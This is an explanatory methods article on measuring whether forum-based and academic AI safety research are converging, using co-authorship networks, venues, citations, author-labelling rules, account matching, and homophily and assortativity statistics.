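# Measuring whether forum-based and academic AI safety research are merging: co-authorship, venues and citations

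## The two research communities and what merging would look like

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. One large branch, AI alignment, concerns how to make a capable system's goals and behaviour agree with human values. Part of this work began on internet forums, above all LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where authors post essays and readers comment. Another part is done at universities, where researchers write papers for peer-reviewed conferences and journals. Publication data can help settle whether the two communities are becoming one field, since most publications list their authors, where they appeared and what they cited.

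No published study appears to directly measure the divide between forum-based and academic AI safety research. Existing studies measure related divides, for example between AI safety and AI ethics (a field more concerned with present harms such as discrimination), or between universities and companies. Their results may not hold for the divide between forums and universities.

Some of the terms here come from bibliometrics, the study of research communities through counts of their publications. A paper is a self-contained research article with named authors and a list of references. Its venue is the journal, conference or conference workshop where it appears or, more loosely, a forum. A preprint is a paper that its authors release before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. Co-authors are people named on the same paper, and a citation is a reference in one work to another.

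For example, the computer science bibliography dblp lists *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024, by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jazwinska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. In a co-authorship network, this record produces ten ties, one for each pair of the five authors. It doesn't show whom they talked to or which forum threads they read. A forum post provides even less information, often just a single author and some links instead of a reference list.

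### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about reasoning and decision-making. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog launched in November 2006 with Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main authors, according to the history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good). Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his earlier posts as its first content. He had already founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and modern alignment research grew largely from his work. But LessWrong has always covered subjects other than AI. An older description on the site starts with human rationality, then turns to technology and the long-term future. Counting every LessWrong author as a safety researcher would therefore include far too many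 people.

The Alignment Forum is narrower. According to the EA Forum, its predecessor, the Agent Foundations Forum, dates from around 2015 and served one theoretical approach to the problem. In July 2018 the LessWrong team opened a beta version of its replacement. LessWrong's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* gave two reasons: researchers from different schools of thought needed to talk to each other, and some of that talk needed a "semi-private forum". The full site opened on 29 October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, LessWrong's lead developer, Habryka (2018), named easier entry for newcomers as a core goal.

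When the AI Alignment Forum launched, its founders explained on LessWrong why they had chosen a forum over a journal. The field had to coordinate many researchers in many organisations with very different approaches. Two decades earlier, they wrote, they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but the internet now allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The forum's later list of questions and answers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, explains that this meant immediate publication, easy linking, and ratings of quality by many readers. The founders still wanted peer review, but thought votes and comments could provide it.

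Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post without review. The forum had about 50 to 100 members in 2018, and its administrators gave the same range in 2021. By then, several hundred people had contributed roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. To become a member, a person needs several existing members to be excited by their work; a professional job in alignment is not enough. Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes the piece to the Alignment Forum. Since August 2021, they can also submit it to the forum for review.

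Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, so a study that collects posts from both sites without removing duplicates counts the same work twice. Members can also promote other people's posts to the Alignment Forum, so having a post there doesn't mean that someone is a member.

The forum was also never wholly separate from universities. At the launch, its founders drew members from MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, as well as from these groups' collaborators. The founders asked 34 early invitees to rate what they wanted to read on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical work averaged 4.4 and new machine learning work 4.2. This suggests that early users did not strongly dislike the kind of research that conferences publish.

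### How academic venues differ

In peer review, an editor or a conference committee sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who criticise it and recommend acceptance or rejection. Most sciences do this through journals. In machine learning, large annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML carry more prestige than journals, and they often recruit reviewers from the people who submitted papers. A preprint server does not use peer review. Its moderators check whether a submission belongs there and leave detailed criticism to readers.

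A forum post can get its first criticism within hours from whoever happens to be interested, but some posts get much more attention than others. The founders of Alignment, a planned journal for the field, observe that informal online work often lacks deep expert review unless it is very popular. They also say that journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, that machine learning conferences over-emphasise short-term capabilities, and that workshops filter poorly and produce no formal publication that helps a career. The founders have an obvious reason to criticise existing venues because they are launching a new one, but others also complain about speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research, said in an interview for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the delay at even the fastest conferences is about three months, which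 he considered very long for work on the newest models.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as good evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes how mainstream AI research earns trust through public benchmarks, shared code and conference review. Navaie thinks these habits suit alignment poorly, because a benchmark rewards good average performance while a safety researcher has to rule out rare disasters. Navaie works at Lancaster University, but the argument would fit on the Alignment Forum, which suggests that a researcher's workplace is a poor guide to the norms they hold.

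### People who belong to both

Many safety researchers fit neither description. In a forum post, Krueger (2023), *Publish or perish*, David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, divided the field into three groups: people in academia, people at companies that build large models, and "the rest", mainly the forums and effective altruism. He was unsure where to put newer organisations such as Redwood Research and provisionally placed them with the rest.

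Company safety teams are a large part of the difficulty because their members publish papers, hire from universities and post on the forums. In January 2026 the blog Windows on Theory (2026) published an essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team about the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. The author crossposted it to LessWrong. That month the blog also published a call for workshops at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Marcus Hutter, an adviser to the planned alignment journal, is both a senior researcher at DeepMind and an honorary professor at the Australian National University (*An Alignment Journal*). A study's result depends partly on how it classifies such people.

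Fellowships deliberately mix the two groups. The best known is MATS, a 12-week programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, many of them from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, according to its call for the winter 2027 cohort. MATS (2026) reports that it has supported more than 500 researchers and that participants have co-authored over 200 papers, which have been cited more than 12,300 times. That is a lot of conventional academic output for a programme so close to the forums. However, the citation total does not show who cited the papers, and citations by university groups with no link to the programme would be stronger evidence of merging than citations by other MATS alumni.

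An earlier survey shows more clearly where the work is published. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 replied, 46% of those eligible. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45%. Some 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS, and only a fifth held a doctorate. Scholars who stayed on for the spring 2024 extension leaned more towards conferences. Of these scholars, 75% had published a paper, a forum post or code, and 57% of those who had published had work accepted at a conference, or roughly two in five of all the extension scholars. The two sets of figures come from different cohorts and different questions, so they do not show a trend. They do show that scholars from the same small programme publish in both kinds of venue. The collaborations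 it starts may stay among its own participants even when the papers go to conferences.

### The evidence that the groups are apart

Most of what people know about the separation comes from interviews, essays and arguments in comment sections. The most scholarly source is the *First Monday* paper by Ahmed and colleagues, a qualitative study of how the field makes and spreads knowledge. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. In their account, it formed when overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) came together. They follow it through four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A newcomer could find reading, training, colleagues and recognition without a university department.

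This supports the idea of a community with its own institutions. It is weaker evidence of distance from academia, because Ahmed and colleagues also find members spread across companies, policy organisations and universities. They also chose not to study parallel research communities in depth, so we can't tell from their work whether alignment researchers keep to themselves more than, say, computer vision specialists do.

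Krueger's post describes why safety researchers outside academia did not write up their work for machine learning venues. When he urged them to, they gave three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they did not know how to write a machine learning paper, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write one. Krueger suspected that not publishing also conveniently protected them from competition, because outsiders had to come and ask them about their work.

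Krueger describes this as a stylised account of a few conversations, and he was arguing for a change in what funders reward. In the replies under the post, one commenter, who works on alignment and neuroscience, estimated that preparing conference papers could cut the research some people get done by half or more. Another answered that publication is a public good. The author does the work while other people get most of the benefit, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. Both commenters can be right, in which case a low publication rate would be weak evidence of how isolated people feel. The first commenter also claimed to reach far more neuroscientists through direct contact and informal writing than peer-reviewed papers would have reached. If so, co-authorship and citation counts miss some real ties between forum and university.

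The three reasons also lead to different expectations. If the obstacle is not knowing how to write a paper, a fellowship or an experienced co-author can remove it, and forum researchers should start to appear at conferences. A closed circle of colleagues is harder to change, because its members could learn to write excellent conference papers and still write them only with each other.

Each side also complains that the other does not read its work. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe a "gulf" and report that some academics find alignment work sloppy and accuse alignment researchers of neglecting earlier literature and reinventing existing work. Researchers in natural language processing have made the same charge about interpretability specifically. Some alignment researchers find academic work slow, incremental, obsessed with credentials and unwilling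 to face the hard problems. Forum readers add that academic papers seldom explain how their results relate to existential risk. Academics can face a large number of posts written in unfamiliar jargon.

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see substantial truth in many of these criticisms and tried to build a venue that would address them. They attached peer-reviewed proceedings to ILIAD, an alignment conference with about 120 attendees. The first issue had nine papers and took more than eight months, which they called "silly". Each submitter had to review two randomly assigned papers, often outside their expertise. This is a small case, but it suggests that the slowness alignment researchers dislike in academia comes partly from reviewing itself, and that they would also encounter it at their own venue.

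There are also signs that the two communities are moving closer. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as very fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the old suspicion to what one feels towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion", but said safety is now a very hot topic in academia. A commenter who later returned to Krueger's post saw "significant movement" towards academic publication over two years. These are all impressions, mostly from people who already deal with both communities, so they probably leave out the people who are furthest apart, such as academics who have never read LessWrong.

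### Four outcomes that look alike

People use "merging" loosely to mean either that forum authors are moving into academic venues or that forum and academic researchers are writing together. For example, if two forum authors who have written together for years send their next piece to NeurIPS, a count of venues would show a move into academia, even though the paper involves no new collaboration. It therefore helps to separate four outcomes.

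In the strict sense, merging means that forum and university researchers write together, use each other's venues and cite each other. In absorption, members of a smaller group take up a larger group's partners, venues and reading, but the larger group takes up little of theirs. In migration, people change venue but keep their collaborators, as the two authors above did. In parallel growth, both groups expand but stay about as separate as they were.

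| Outcome | Co-authorship | Venues | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Mixed papers make up a growing share of the total | People from both groups publish in both kinds of venue | Each group cites the other more |
| Absorption | Members of the smaller group write mainly with the larger group and less with one another | The smaller group's own venue empties | The smaller group cites the larger one more, with little in return |
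| Migration | The same people keep writing together | Forum authors appear at conferences | Each group still cites mostly itself, though more of the cited works are papers |
| Parallel growth | More mixed papers, but a steady share | Each group stays mostly where it was | More citations across the divide, but a steady share |

Parallel growth is the pattern most easily mistaken for merging. A field might publish 200 papers in one year, 20 of them with authors from both groups, and 1,000 papers some years later, 100 of them with authors from both. The number of mixed papers would have increased fivefold, but their share would still be 10%. AI safety has grown so fast that almost any raw count of contacts between the groups will have gone up.

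Venue data alone cannot distinguish merging, absorption and migration, because forum authors appear at conferences in all three cases. Co-authorship data can separate migration from the other two. Telling merging from absorption requires counting citations separately in each direction, or checking whether academics have begun to use the forums.

It is also unclear which community would absorb the other. Academic machine learning is much larger, but safety research has been shifting towards companies and non-profits with more money and computing power. If a forum author and a university researcher both take jobs at Anthropic and write a paper there, a study that labels them by their original communities would count the paper as a tie between the forum and academia, even though both communities have lost a member to a third.

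Different parts of the field may also be moving in different directions. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel describe a large and growing body of alignment work at machine learning conferences and inside companies, most of it experimental, while abstract and long-term theory still lacks a good academic home and stays largely on the forums. Experimental researchers could be merging with academia while theorists stay on the forums, in which case a single figure for the whole field would describe neither group.

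## Deciding who counts as a forum researcher and who as an academic

To count collaborations between forum and academic researchers, an analyst must first choose a corpus (the set of works to analyse) and decide which group each author belongs to. Both choices greatly affect the count. For example, a four-author paper can contain from zero to four ties between the groups, depending on the rule used to label authors.

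Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. They defend a broad definition that covers any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. They argue that, in practice, many safety researchers and organisations use a narrower definition centred on catastrophic risks from future systems. A corpus built on the broad definition would include many university researchers with no connection to LessWrong, so forum authors would be a small minority. Forum authors would make up much more of a corpus built on the narrow definition, and the academics remaining in it would be the ones most likely to know them already.

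### Choosing the works

The easiest method is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) did this with papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, and labelled a paper "AI safety & reliability" if it contained at least one word from a list. Such searches misclassify many papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested a keyword filter that caught 90.67% of safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41.3%, so they had a language model check the papers it selected.

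False positives are especially harmful here because safety research is a small field. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, compares an estimate of fewer than 400 full-time safety researchers with the 15,920 people who submitted papers to the NeurIPS conference in 2019. If a keyword search wrongly included 1% of those people, it would add about 160 academics to a field that small. Keyword searches also miss people who describe relevant work in other terms. An engineer who studies how to shut down a machine safely may never use the word "corrigibility", the forum term for an AI system's willingness to accept correction. Forum posts often have no abstract to search.

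Expert reading lists contain fewer irrelevant papers, but they are narrow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) started from four papers chosen by expert judgement, all from AI companies and each with more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar, and expanded to a sample of 94. This suited the study's purpose, a close reading of the dominant approach, but a similar list would measure merging poorly because it would leave out forum theorists, newcomers and most academics with few citations. An older app, *AI Safety Papers*, used a hand-picked database that could also include blog posts, and users could filter it by organisation or researcher. Even so, the people who decide which papers are valuable to AI safety probably know their own community's work best.

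A third method is to list safety organisations and collect what their staff publish. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical safety work, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Redwood Research, the MATS fellowship, several professors' research groups and a few individuals. The author estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and described the final figures as intuitive guesses. A list like this leaves out academics who work on safety in an ordinary computer science department, unless the compiler knows of them. Among the technical entries, the only group at a Chinese university is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. The list also omits most independent forum authors.

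A text classifier trained on examples of safety research can find work that a person would overlook. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* reports that a classifier trained on alignment articles found relevant ones that were missing from the original collection. But if most of the training examples come from the forums, the classifier will tend to select academic papers that resemble forum writing, and the two groups will look more alike than they are.

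Newer studies often use general language models as classifiers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how safety research treats anti-Blackness, had one model sort papers by title and abstract and a second model re-code samples of them. One author then reviewed every disagreement. This is a sensible check, but it misses mistakes that both models make. The study also released its labels so that researchers could contest them. This would help even more in a study of forums and academia, where many authors could object to how they were classified.

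### A database read by Claude

Following citations outward from a few known papers can produce a much larger corpus. In 2026 a LessWrong user called Corm did this with Anthropic's Claude models and described the result in *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*. Corm first asked Claude to find as many safety papers, and existing lists of them, as it could, which produced about 350 seed papers. Corm then collected every paper that cited at least three of the seeds, about 8,000 in all. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety and recorded their authors, years, summaries and tags. The database held close to 4,000 papers when Corm announced it. The seeds presumably account for some of the additional papers, and readers can also submit papers.

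Claude therefore rejected about 5,000 of the 8,000 papers, and Corm reports no human check of those rejections. Corm warns that the database favours work close to the seeds, probably misses papers from 2020 and 2021, and under-represents blog posts and other work not on arXiv. After a commenter suggested two online publications, Corm found that the database was missing two articles from Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, and everything from the machine learning journal Distill. The original search had found only a couple of forum posts, and Corm could not think of a good systematic way to collect more. Corm has since finished a first version of a separate section for posts.

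These gaps are tolerable in a tool for finding papers, but they are serious when measuring whether the two communities are merging. The original database includes forum authors almost entirely through their conventional papers. It leaves out someone who has written fifty influential posts and no papers, so the forum community would seem to consist of people who already publish conventional papers.

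The three-citation rule also distorts trends. If most of the seeds date from 2020 or later, as the database's scope suggests, a paper from early 2020 could cite hardly any of them, while one from 2026 could cite hundreds. The corpus would grow even if the field did not. The rule is also a bad way to choose papers for testing whether two groups cite each other, because it requires papers to cite the same core works. A university group that ignored those works would be missing from the data, making the field look more united than it is.

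### Four authors and six ties

Once a study has its corpus, it has to label each author. A paper might have four authors: a doctoral student, a professor, a company researcher and a researcher at a non-profit. The student's first public research was a LessWrong post. The company researcher began with conference papers and started posting later. The professor and the non-profit researcher have never posted. One fellowship supported all four. The paper creates six co-authorship ties, one for each pair.

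| Labelling rule | One group | The other group | Ties between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever posted on a forum | Student, company researcher | Professor, non-profit researcher | 4 of 6 |
| First public research was a post | Student | Professor, company researcher, non-profit researcher | 3 of 6 |
| Currently works or studies at a university | Student, professor | Company researcher, non-profit researcher | 4 of 6 |
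| Backed by the fellowship | All four | Nobody | 0 of 6 |

If *f* of a paper's *n* authors belong to one group and the rest to the other, *f* × (*n* − *f*) of its *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 ties are between groups. For example, if the "ever posted" rule puts two of a paper's four authors in each group, 2 × 2 = 4 of its 6 ties are between groups.

The university rule also gives four ties, but only two of them are the same. The student and the professor count as a link between the forum and academia under "ever posted", but as two colleagues under the university rule. The employer rule would give five ties if a study put companies and non-profits in separate groups.

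"Ever posted" is easy to apply, but nobody can lose the label, so the forum group can only grow. A professor who posts once to advertise a paper joins it permanently. The results also depend on when the study is done. Suppose the company researcher's first post came a year after the joint paper. A study done when the paper came out would show three ties between the groups, and the same study repeated two years later would show four. The groups would seem to have moved closer together, although the paper's authors had not changed.

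A person's first public work never changes, so the second rule avoids this problem. It is the most useful rule for finding out whether people who started on the forums have moved into academia. However, it requires a good record of early writing, which people may have deleted or published under another name. It also gives the same label to a daily forum contributor and to someone who wrote one post as an undergraduate and then spent ten years at a university.

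Employers are easier to look up because catalogues such as OpenAlex record the institutions on each paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* used institutional identifiers and divided the credit for each paper, so an institution with two of ten authors received 0.20 of the credit. In the four-author example, a university that employed the professor and taught the student would receive half. This method works well for comparing companies with universities, but it counts a forum regular as an academic as soon as they take a university job, even if they keep the same collaborators.

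Lists of current employers also go out of date. The 2025 growth analysis places David Krueger's group at Cambridge, although Krueger is now at the University of Montreal. A study can avoid this by using the employer named on each paper.

Under a funding-based label, a paper is organisation-backed if it has a verified tie to a listed AI safety organisation, fellowship or funder. Counting such papers can show how far these institutions' support reaches, but not whether forum and university researchers are working together, because fellowships recruit from both. In the example, all four authors get the same fellowship label, which hides the differences between them.

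Some studies label authors by subject instead. Roytburg and Miller used the keywords in each author's papers, which makes sense for separating safety from ethics but doesn't show whether someone came from a forum.

For a study of merging, "first public research was a post" is probably the best main rule. Researchers could then repeat the analysis, this time classifying authors by the employer named on each paper. If collaboration between the groups rises under both rules, the increase is less likely to come from the labels. Some authors belong to both groups, so it would also help to give them their own category and report how much the result depends on them.

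### Matching forum accounts to paper authors

The two rules about posting only work if researchers can tell which forum account belongs to which paper author. The closest well-tested precedent is *An open dataset of scholars on Twitter* (Mongeon, Bowman and Costas, 2022), which matched paper authors to Twitter accounts. Mongeon and colleagues assumed that the people who tweet a paper often include one of its authors, so they compared the authors' names in OpenAlex with the names of the Twitter users who had tweeted the paper. They started with strict comparisons, such as identical full names, and moved to looser ones, such as a surname and first initial.

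They checked the results against 13,208 authors who had listed their Twitter accounts on ORCID, a service that gives each researcher a permanent identifier. Precision, the share of proposed matches that were right, was 0.958. Recall, the share of known pairs that the method found, was 0.623, so it missed more than a third of them.

Misses like these could make the forum and academia look more mixed than they are. Suppose a study finds 62.3% of forum authors' accounts, misses the rest at random, and labels everyone else an academic. When two forum authors write a paper together, the study has about a 39% chance (0.623 × 0.623) of identifying both and about a 47% chance of identifying only one. If it identifies only one, it wrongly records a collaboration between a forum author and an academic. The study would also miss some real collaborations between the two groups, so the overall error depends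 on how often forum authors write with each other.

Matching might work less well on LessWrong than on Twitter. Mongeon and colleagues got most of their matches from Twitter's profile names, which often contain a person's real name. When they used only handles, the short account names, recall was about 0.06. Their example of someone the method could never match is a Jane Smith who calls herself "squirl1". LessWrong usernames range from full names to invented names like that one. Corm's profile, for instance, gives only a first name.

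An earlier study, *Scholars on Twitter* (2017), also compared countries, affiliations, e-mail details and profile descriptions. Comparing these can help when names are ambiguous, but many forum profiles are too short for that.

In the LessWrong thread *Please use real names, especially for Alignment Forum*, one user complained about having to remember which username belonged to which researcher, and wrote a script that displayed full names. For some frequent posters who had not entered a name, the script relied on a table made by hand. A member of the site's team explained that accounts have a separate full-name field, which the Alignment Forum showed by default. LessWrong did not show it because people had not agreed to display their names there. Software can request this field directly, so it is the obvious place to start. The team had filled it in for active users of the older Agent Foundations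 Forum who gave permission in a survey, so matching will probably work better for established alignment researchers than for newer or occasional posters.

Some people have good reasons to keep their forum and academic identities apart. *The Ethics of Posting*, an EA Forum essay, distinguishes between real-name accounts, lasting pseudonyms that build their own reputations, and burner accounts. A pseudonym is fairly easy to handle if its owner has publicly linked it to a real name. Otherwise, researchers could work out the owner's identity from their writing or contacts, but publishing the result could expose someone who wanted to stay anonymous. It is better to keep such accounts as unmatched forum authors and report how many there are. Burner accounts add another error because they can make one person's posts look like the work of several people.

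Shared names cause the opposite mistake by turning two people into one. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which analyses more than seven million computer science papers from OpenAlex, reports 96% accuracy in a manual check of 100 author names. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be between about 90% and 99%. Even a low error rate can matter in a network, because merging the records of a forum author and an unrelated professor with the same name makes two unconnected groups appear linked. OpenAlex also sometimes gives one person several identifiers, as Mongeon and colleagues note, which divides that person's papers and collaborators between records.

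Duplicate posts are easier to fix. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share user accounts, so a study can match authors across the two sites and drop the second copy of a post. Duplicates on the EA Forum are harder to find. Corm's post about the Claude database appeared there and on LessWrong at different web addresses, with different comments below each copy. A program that removed duplicates by address would count it twice, but comparing titles, dates and text would catch it. A post that announces a paper needs a separate decision, because it may be a summary, a full copy or a longer informal version of the same research.

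Bylines are harder to correct. One member of a team may post the team's work from their own account and name their colleagues only in the text. A co-authorship study would then record one author and no ties, while the same project on arXiv might have eight authors and 28 ties. As teams start writing papers about work they would once have posted, the number of recorded collaborations could jump even though the teams work together as before. Researchers can reduce this error by reading the acknowledgements in a sample of posts.

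Most datasets omit comments, even though comments far outnumber posts on the Alignment Forum and a single one can contain an objection that changes the original argument. An academic who never posts but regularly criticises other people's work in the comments is engaging with the forum. Counting only people who write posts would miss this academic, while counting all accounts would give them the same label as someone who left a single "thank you". A separate category for substantial commenters would be more accurate, but someone would have to decide what counts as substantial.

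### Open data to start from

A new study could start from StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, an open collection of papers, forum posts, blogs, video transcripts and other documents. It is maintained by volunteers who also run the AI Safety Info site, and it grew out of the dataset that Kirchner and colleagues made in 2022. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives a total of 14,271 documents. Each has a title, full text, authors, date and web address. Forum posts can also have tags, comment counts and karma, a score based on readers' votes. Papers can have a journal reference, a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) and a bibliography.

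This is enough to begin matching names across forums and papers, but the collection covers neither completely. It includes selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum, and the code can remove posts that lack certain tags. According to O'Connell, who worked on the dataset, it included arXiv papers that a text classifier gave a confidence score above 75%. Because posts and papers are selected by different rules, a rise in the proportion of papers from one version to the next could come from a change in tagging or in the classifier. According to the dataset's page, its LessWrong posts also lean heavily towards doom and existential risk, so they are a poor sample of what forum authors write about.

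The public copy of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* on Hugging Face can also be out of date. In August 2024 its data files were about nine months old. Anyone studying recent years should rerun the collection code and save a dated copy, so that other researchers can repeat the analysis on the same documents. They would also need to collect the text of comments separately, because the dataset includes only the number of comments.

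Other public scripts collect Alignment Forum posts and the publication lists of OpenAI and DeepMind. These can add company researchers whom a forum-only search would miss, but they still require human judgement. With the OpenAI list, for example, someone has to mark which papers are about safety and fill in any missing authors by hand.

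## How a co-authorship network measures separation

Once a study has a corpus and a label for every author, building the network is mostly mechanical. Newman (2000), in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, built such networks from databases of physics, biomedical and computer science papers. A program reads each paper's author list, adds a point for every new name and links each pair of co-authors. Two people who write several papers together still have only one link.

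A co-authorship network cannot connect people who always work alone to anyone else. Newman mentions the mathematician Lucien Godeaux, who wrote 643 of his 644 papers alone. No chain of co-authors links him to Paul Erdős, the prolific mathematician from whom others like to count their distance. A forum author who always posts alone would look just as isolated, even if many academics discussed the posts.

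The ties also don't show which papers produced them. Three people who wrote one paper together form the same triangle as three people who wrote three papers, one per pair. Vasques Filho and O'Neale (2020), in *Structure Dynamics of Evolving Scientific Networks*, therefore also analyse the original network, which links authors to papers. A study of merging should also keep this network, because some of the checks below need it.

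### How much each tie should count

Two people who wrote a paper alone probably know each other better than two people from a list of fifty. Newman's solution is to give a tie less weight when the paper has more authors. For each paper that two people share, their tie gains 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the paper's number of authors:

*w* = sum of 1/(*n* − 1) over all the papers they wrote together

In Newman's example, two authors share three papers, which have four, two and three authors. Their tie has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6, or about 1.83. The formula assumes that authors divide their time equally among their co-authors, which Newman calls a rough approximation. Under this formula, the weights of an author's ties add up to the number of papers they wrote with other people.

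*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social science PhD students who mapped collaborations in the field, uses 1/√(*n* − 1) and calls this "Newman's weighting", but Newman's paper uses a different formula. The difference is large for big teams. The table gives the total weight that one paper adds to the network.

| Authors on the paper | Every tie counts as 1 | 1/√(*n* − 1) | 1/(*n* − 1) |
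|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 230 | 30 |

A 60-author paper counts as much as 230 two-author papers with the square root, but only 30 with Newman's formula. The square root may be a reasonable choice, since ten people who meet every day can all know each other well. But a study should report which formula it used and check whether its result holds with the other.

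### Unequal growth

The most direct measure of separation is homophily, the share of ties that join members of the same group. If 80% of ties stay within the groups, the other 20% cross between them. When one group grows faster than the other, a rise in the crossing share over time may not mean that the groups are merging.

Suppose a field has 100 forum authors and 100 academics in year 1. By year 2 it still has 100 forum authors, but it has 900 academics. To keep the arithmetic simple, every author has ten ties in both years.

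| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ties between two forum authors | 400 | 200 |
| Ties between two academics | 400 | 4,200 |
| Ties that cross | 200 | 600 |
| Share of all ties that cross | 20% | 12% |
| Share expected under proportional mixing | 50% | 18% |
| Observed share divided by expected share | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Share of forum authors' ties that go to academics | 20% | 60% |
| Share of academics' ties that go to forum authors | 20% | 6.7% |

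The number of crossing ties has tripled, while their share of all ties has fallen from 20% to 12%. We can compare these shares with those expected under proportional mixing, where people choose co-authors without regard to group. If *p* is the share of tie ends that belong to forum authors, the expected crossing share is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). In year 1, *p* is 0.5 and the expected share is 50%. In year 2, *p* is 0.1 and the expected share is 18%, because most possible partners are now academics. The actual share has therefore risen from 40% to 67% of the expected share, so the groups are less separate than before by this measure.

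In year 1, a typical forum author had two academics among ten ties, and in year 2 the same author has six. A typical academic also had two ties to forum authors in year 1 but now has fewer than one. In a survey, forum authors would therefore correctly report working more with academics, while academics would correctly report working less with forum authors. Ties between forum authors have also halved, so the change looks more like absorption of the forum group than merging in the strict sense.

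The two groups' percentages depend on how a study counts ties. The 20% in year 1 comes from counting ties for each author, so a tie between two forum authors counts twice. If a study counts each tie once, 200 of the 600 ties that involve a forum author connect to the other group, which gives 33%. Roytburg and Miller seem to count each tie once in their study of safety and ethics, since they report shares of the collaborations that involve a researcher from each field. Their percentages are not directly comparable with the ones in the table.

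The expected share also depends heavily on how many ties authors in each group have. If academics in year 2 had 15 ties each and forum authors still had 10, the expected share would be 12.8%, not 18%. The observed 12% would then be 93% of the share expected by chance, which would mean almost no separation. Academics could easily have more ties, for example because their papers have longer author lists. A study should therefore calculate *p* from ties, not from the number of people.

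### Assortativity

Assortativity puts homophily on a scale where 0 means proportional mixing and 1 means that no ties cross. Newman (2002), in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it as:

*r* = (observed share within groups − expected share within groups) / (1 − expected share within groups)

With only two groups, this equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed crossing share to the expected one. In the example, it falls from 0.60 in year 1 to 0.33. The year 1 value is close to the 0.586 Newman calculated for American college football, where teams mostly play others in their own conference.

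Negative assortativity means that people prefer co-authors from the other group, but its lowest possible value is closer to zero when the groups differ in size. In year 2, forum authors hold only a tenth of the tie ends, so at most 20% of ties can link the two groups. Even if every forum author wrote only with academics, assortativity would be −0.11.

Unequal group sizes also cause a more serious problem. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (2022) shows that the measure can give different values to networks whose groups mix in the same way, just because the group sizes differ. An odds ratio, which measures preference and doesn't change just because one group gets bigger, can show how much this might matter in year 2. Here it is the number of ties between forum authors times the number between academics, divided by the square of half the crossing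 ties. It falls from 400 × 400 / 100² = 16 to 200 × 4,200 / 300² = 9.3, so the preference for one's own group has weakened. But if it had stayed at 16, assortativity would still have dropped from 0.60 to 0.43. More than half of the fall to 0.33 would therefore have happened without any change in preference.

Assortativity alone can also hide differences between the groups. Suppose 40 forum authors have six ties each and 40 academics have two each, with 90 ties between forum authors, 10 between academics and 60 across the groups. Assortativity is exactly zero, but forum authors have three quarters of their ties within their own group and academics have only one quarter within theirs, because forum authors are much more active. Whether this counts as a well-mixed field is debatable. A study should always report these two shares next to the assortativity so that readers can see the difference.

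### Shuffling labels and rewiring ties

Even in a field with no real separation, the crossing share won't exactly match the expected share. Researchers use null models to find out how much the shares could differ by chance. Two null models are standard in this kind of work.

A researcher can shuffle the labels by keeping the network fixed and randomly reassigning "forum" and "academic", with the same number of each. The researcher then measures the share of co-author links that cross between the two groups, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and checks how often the shuffled networks are at least as separate as the real one. If they almost never are, the labels are related to who writes with whom.

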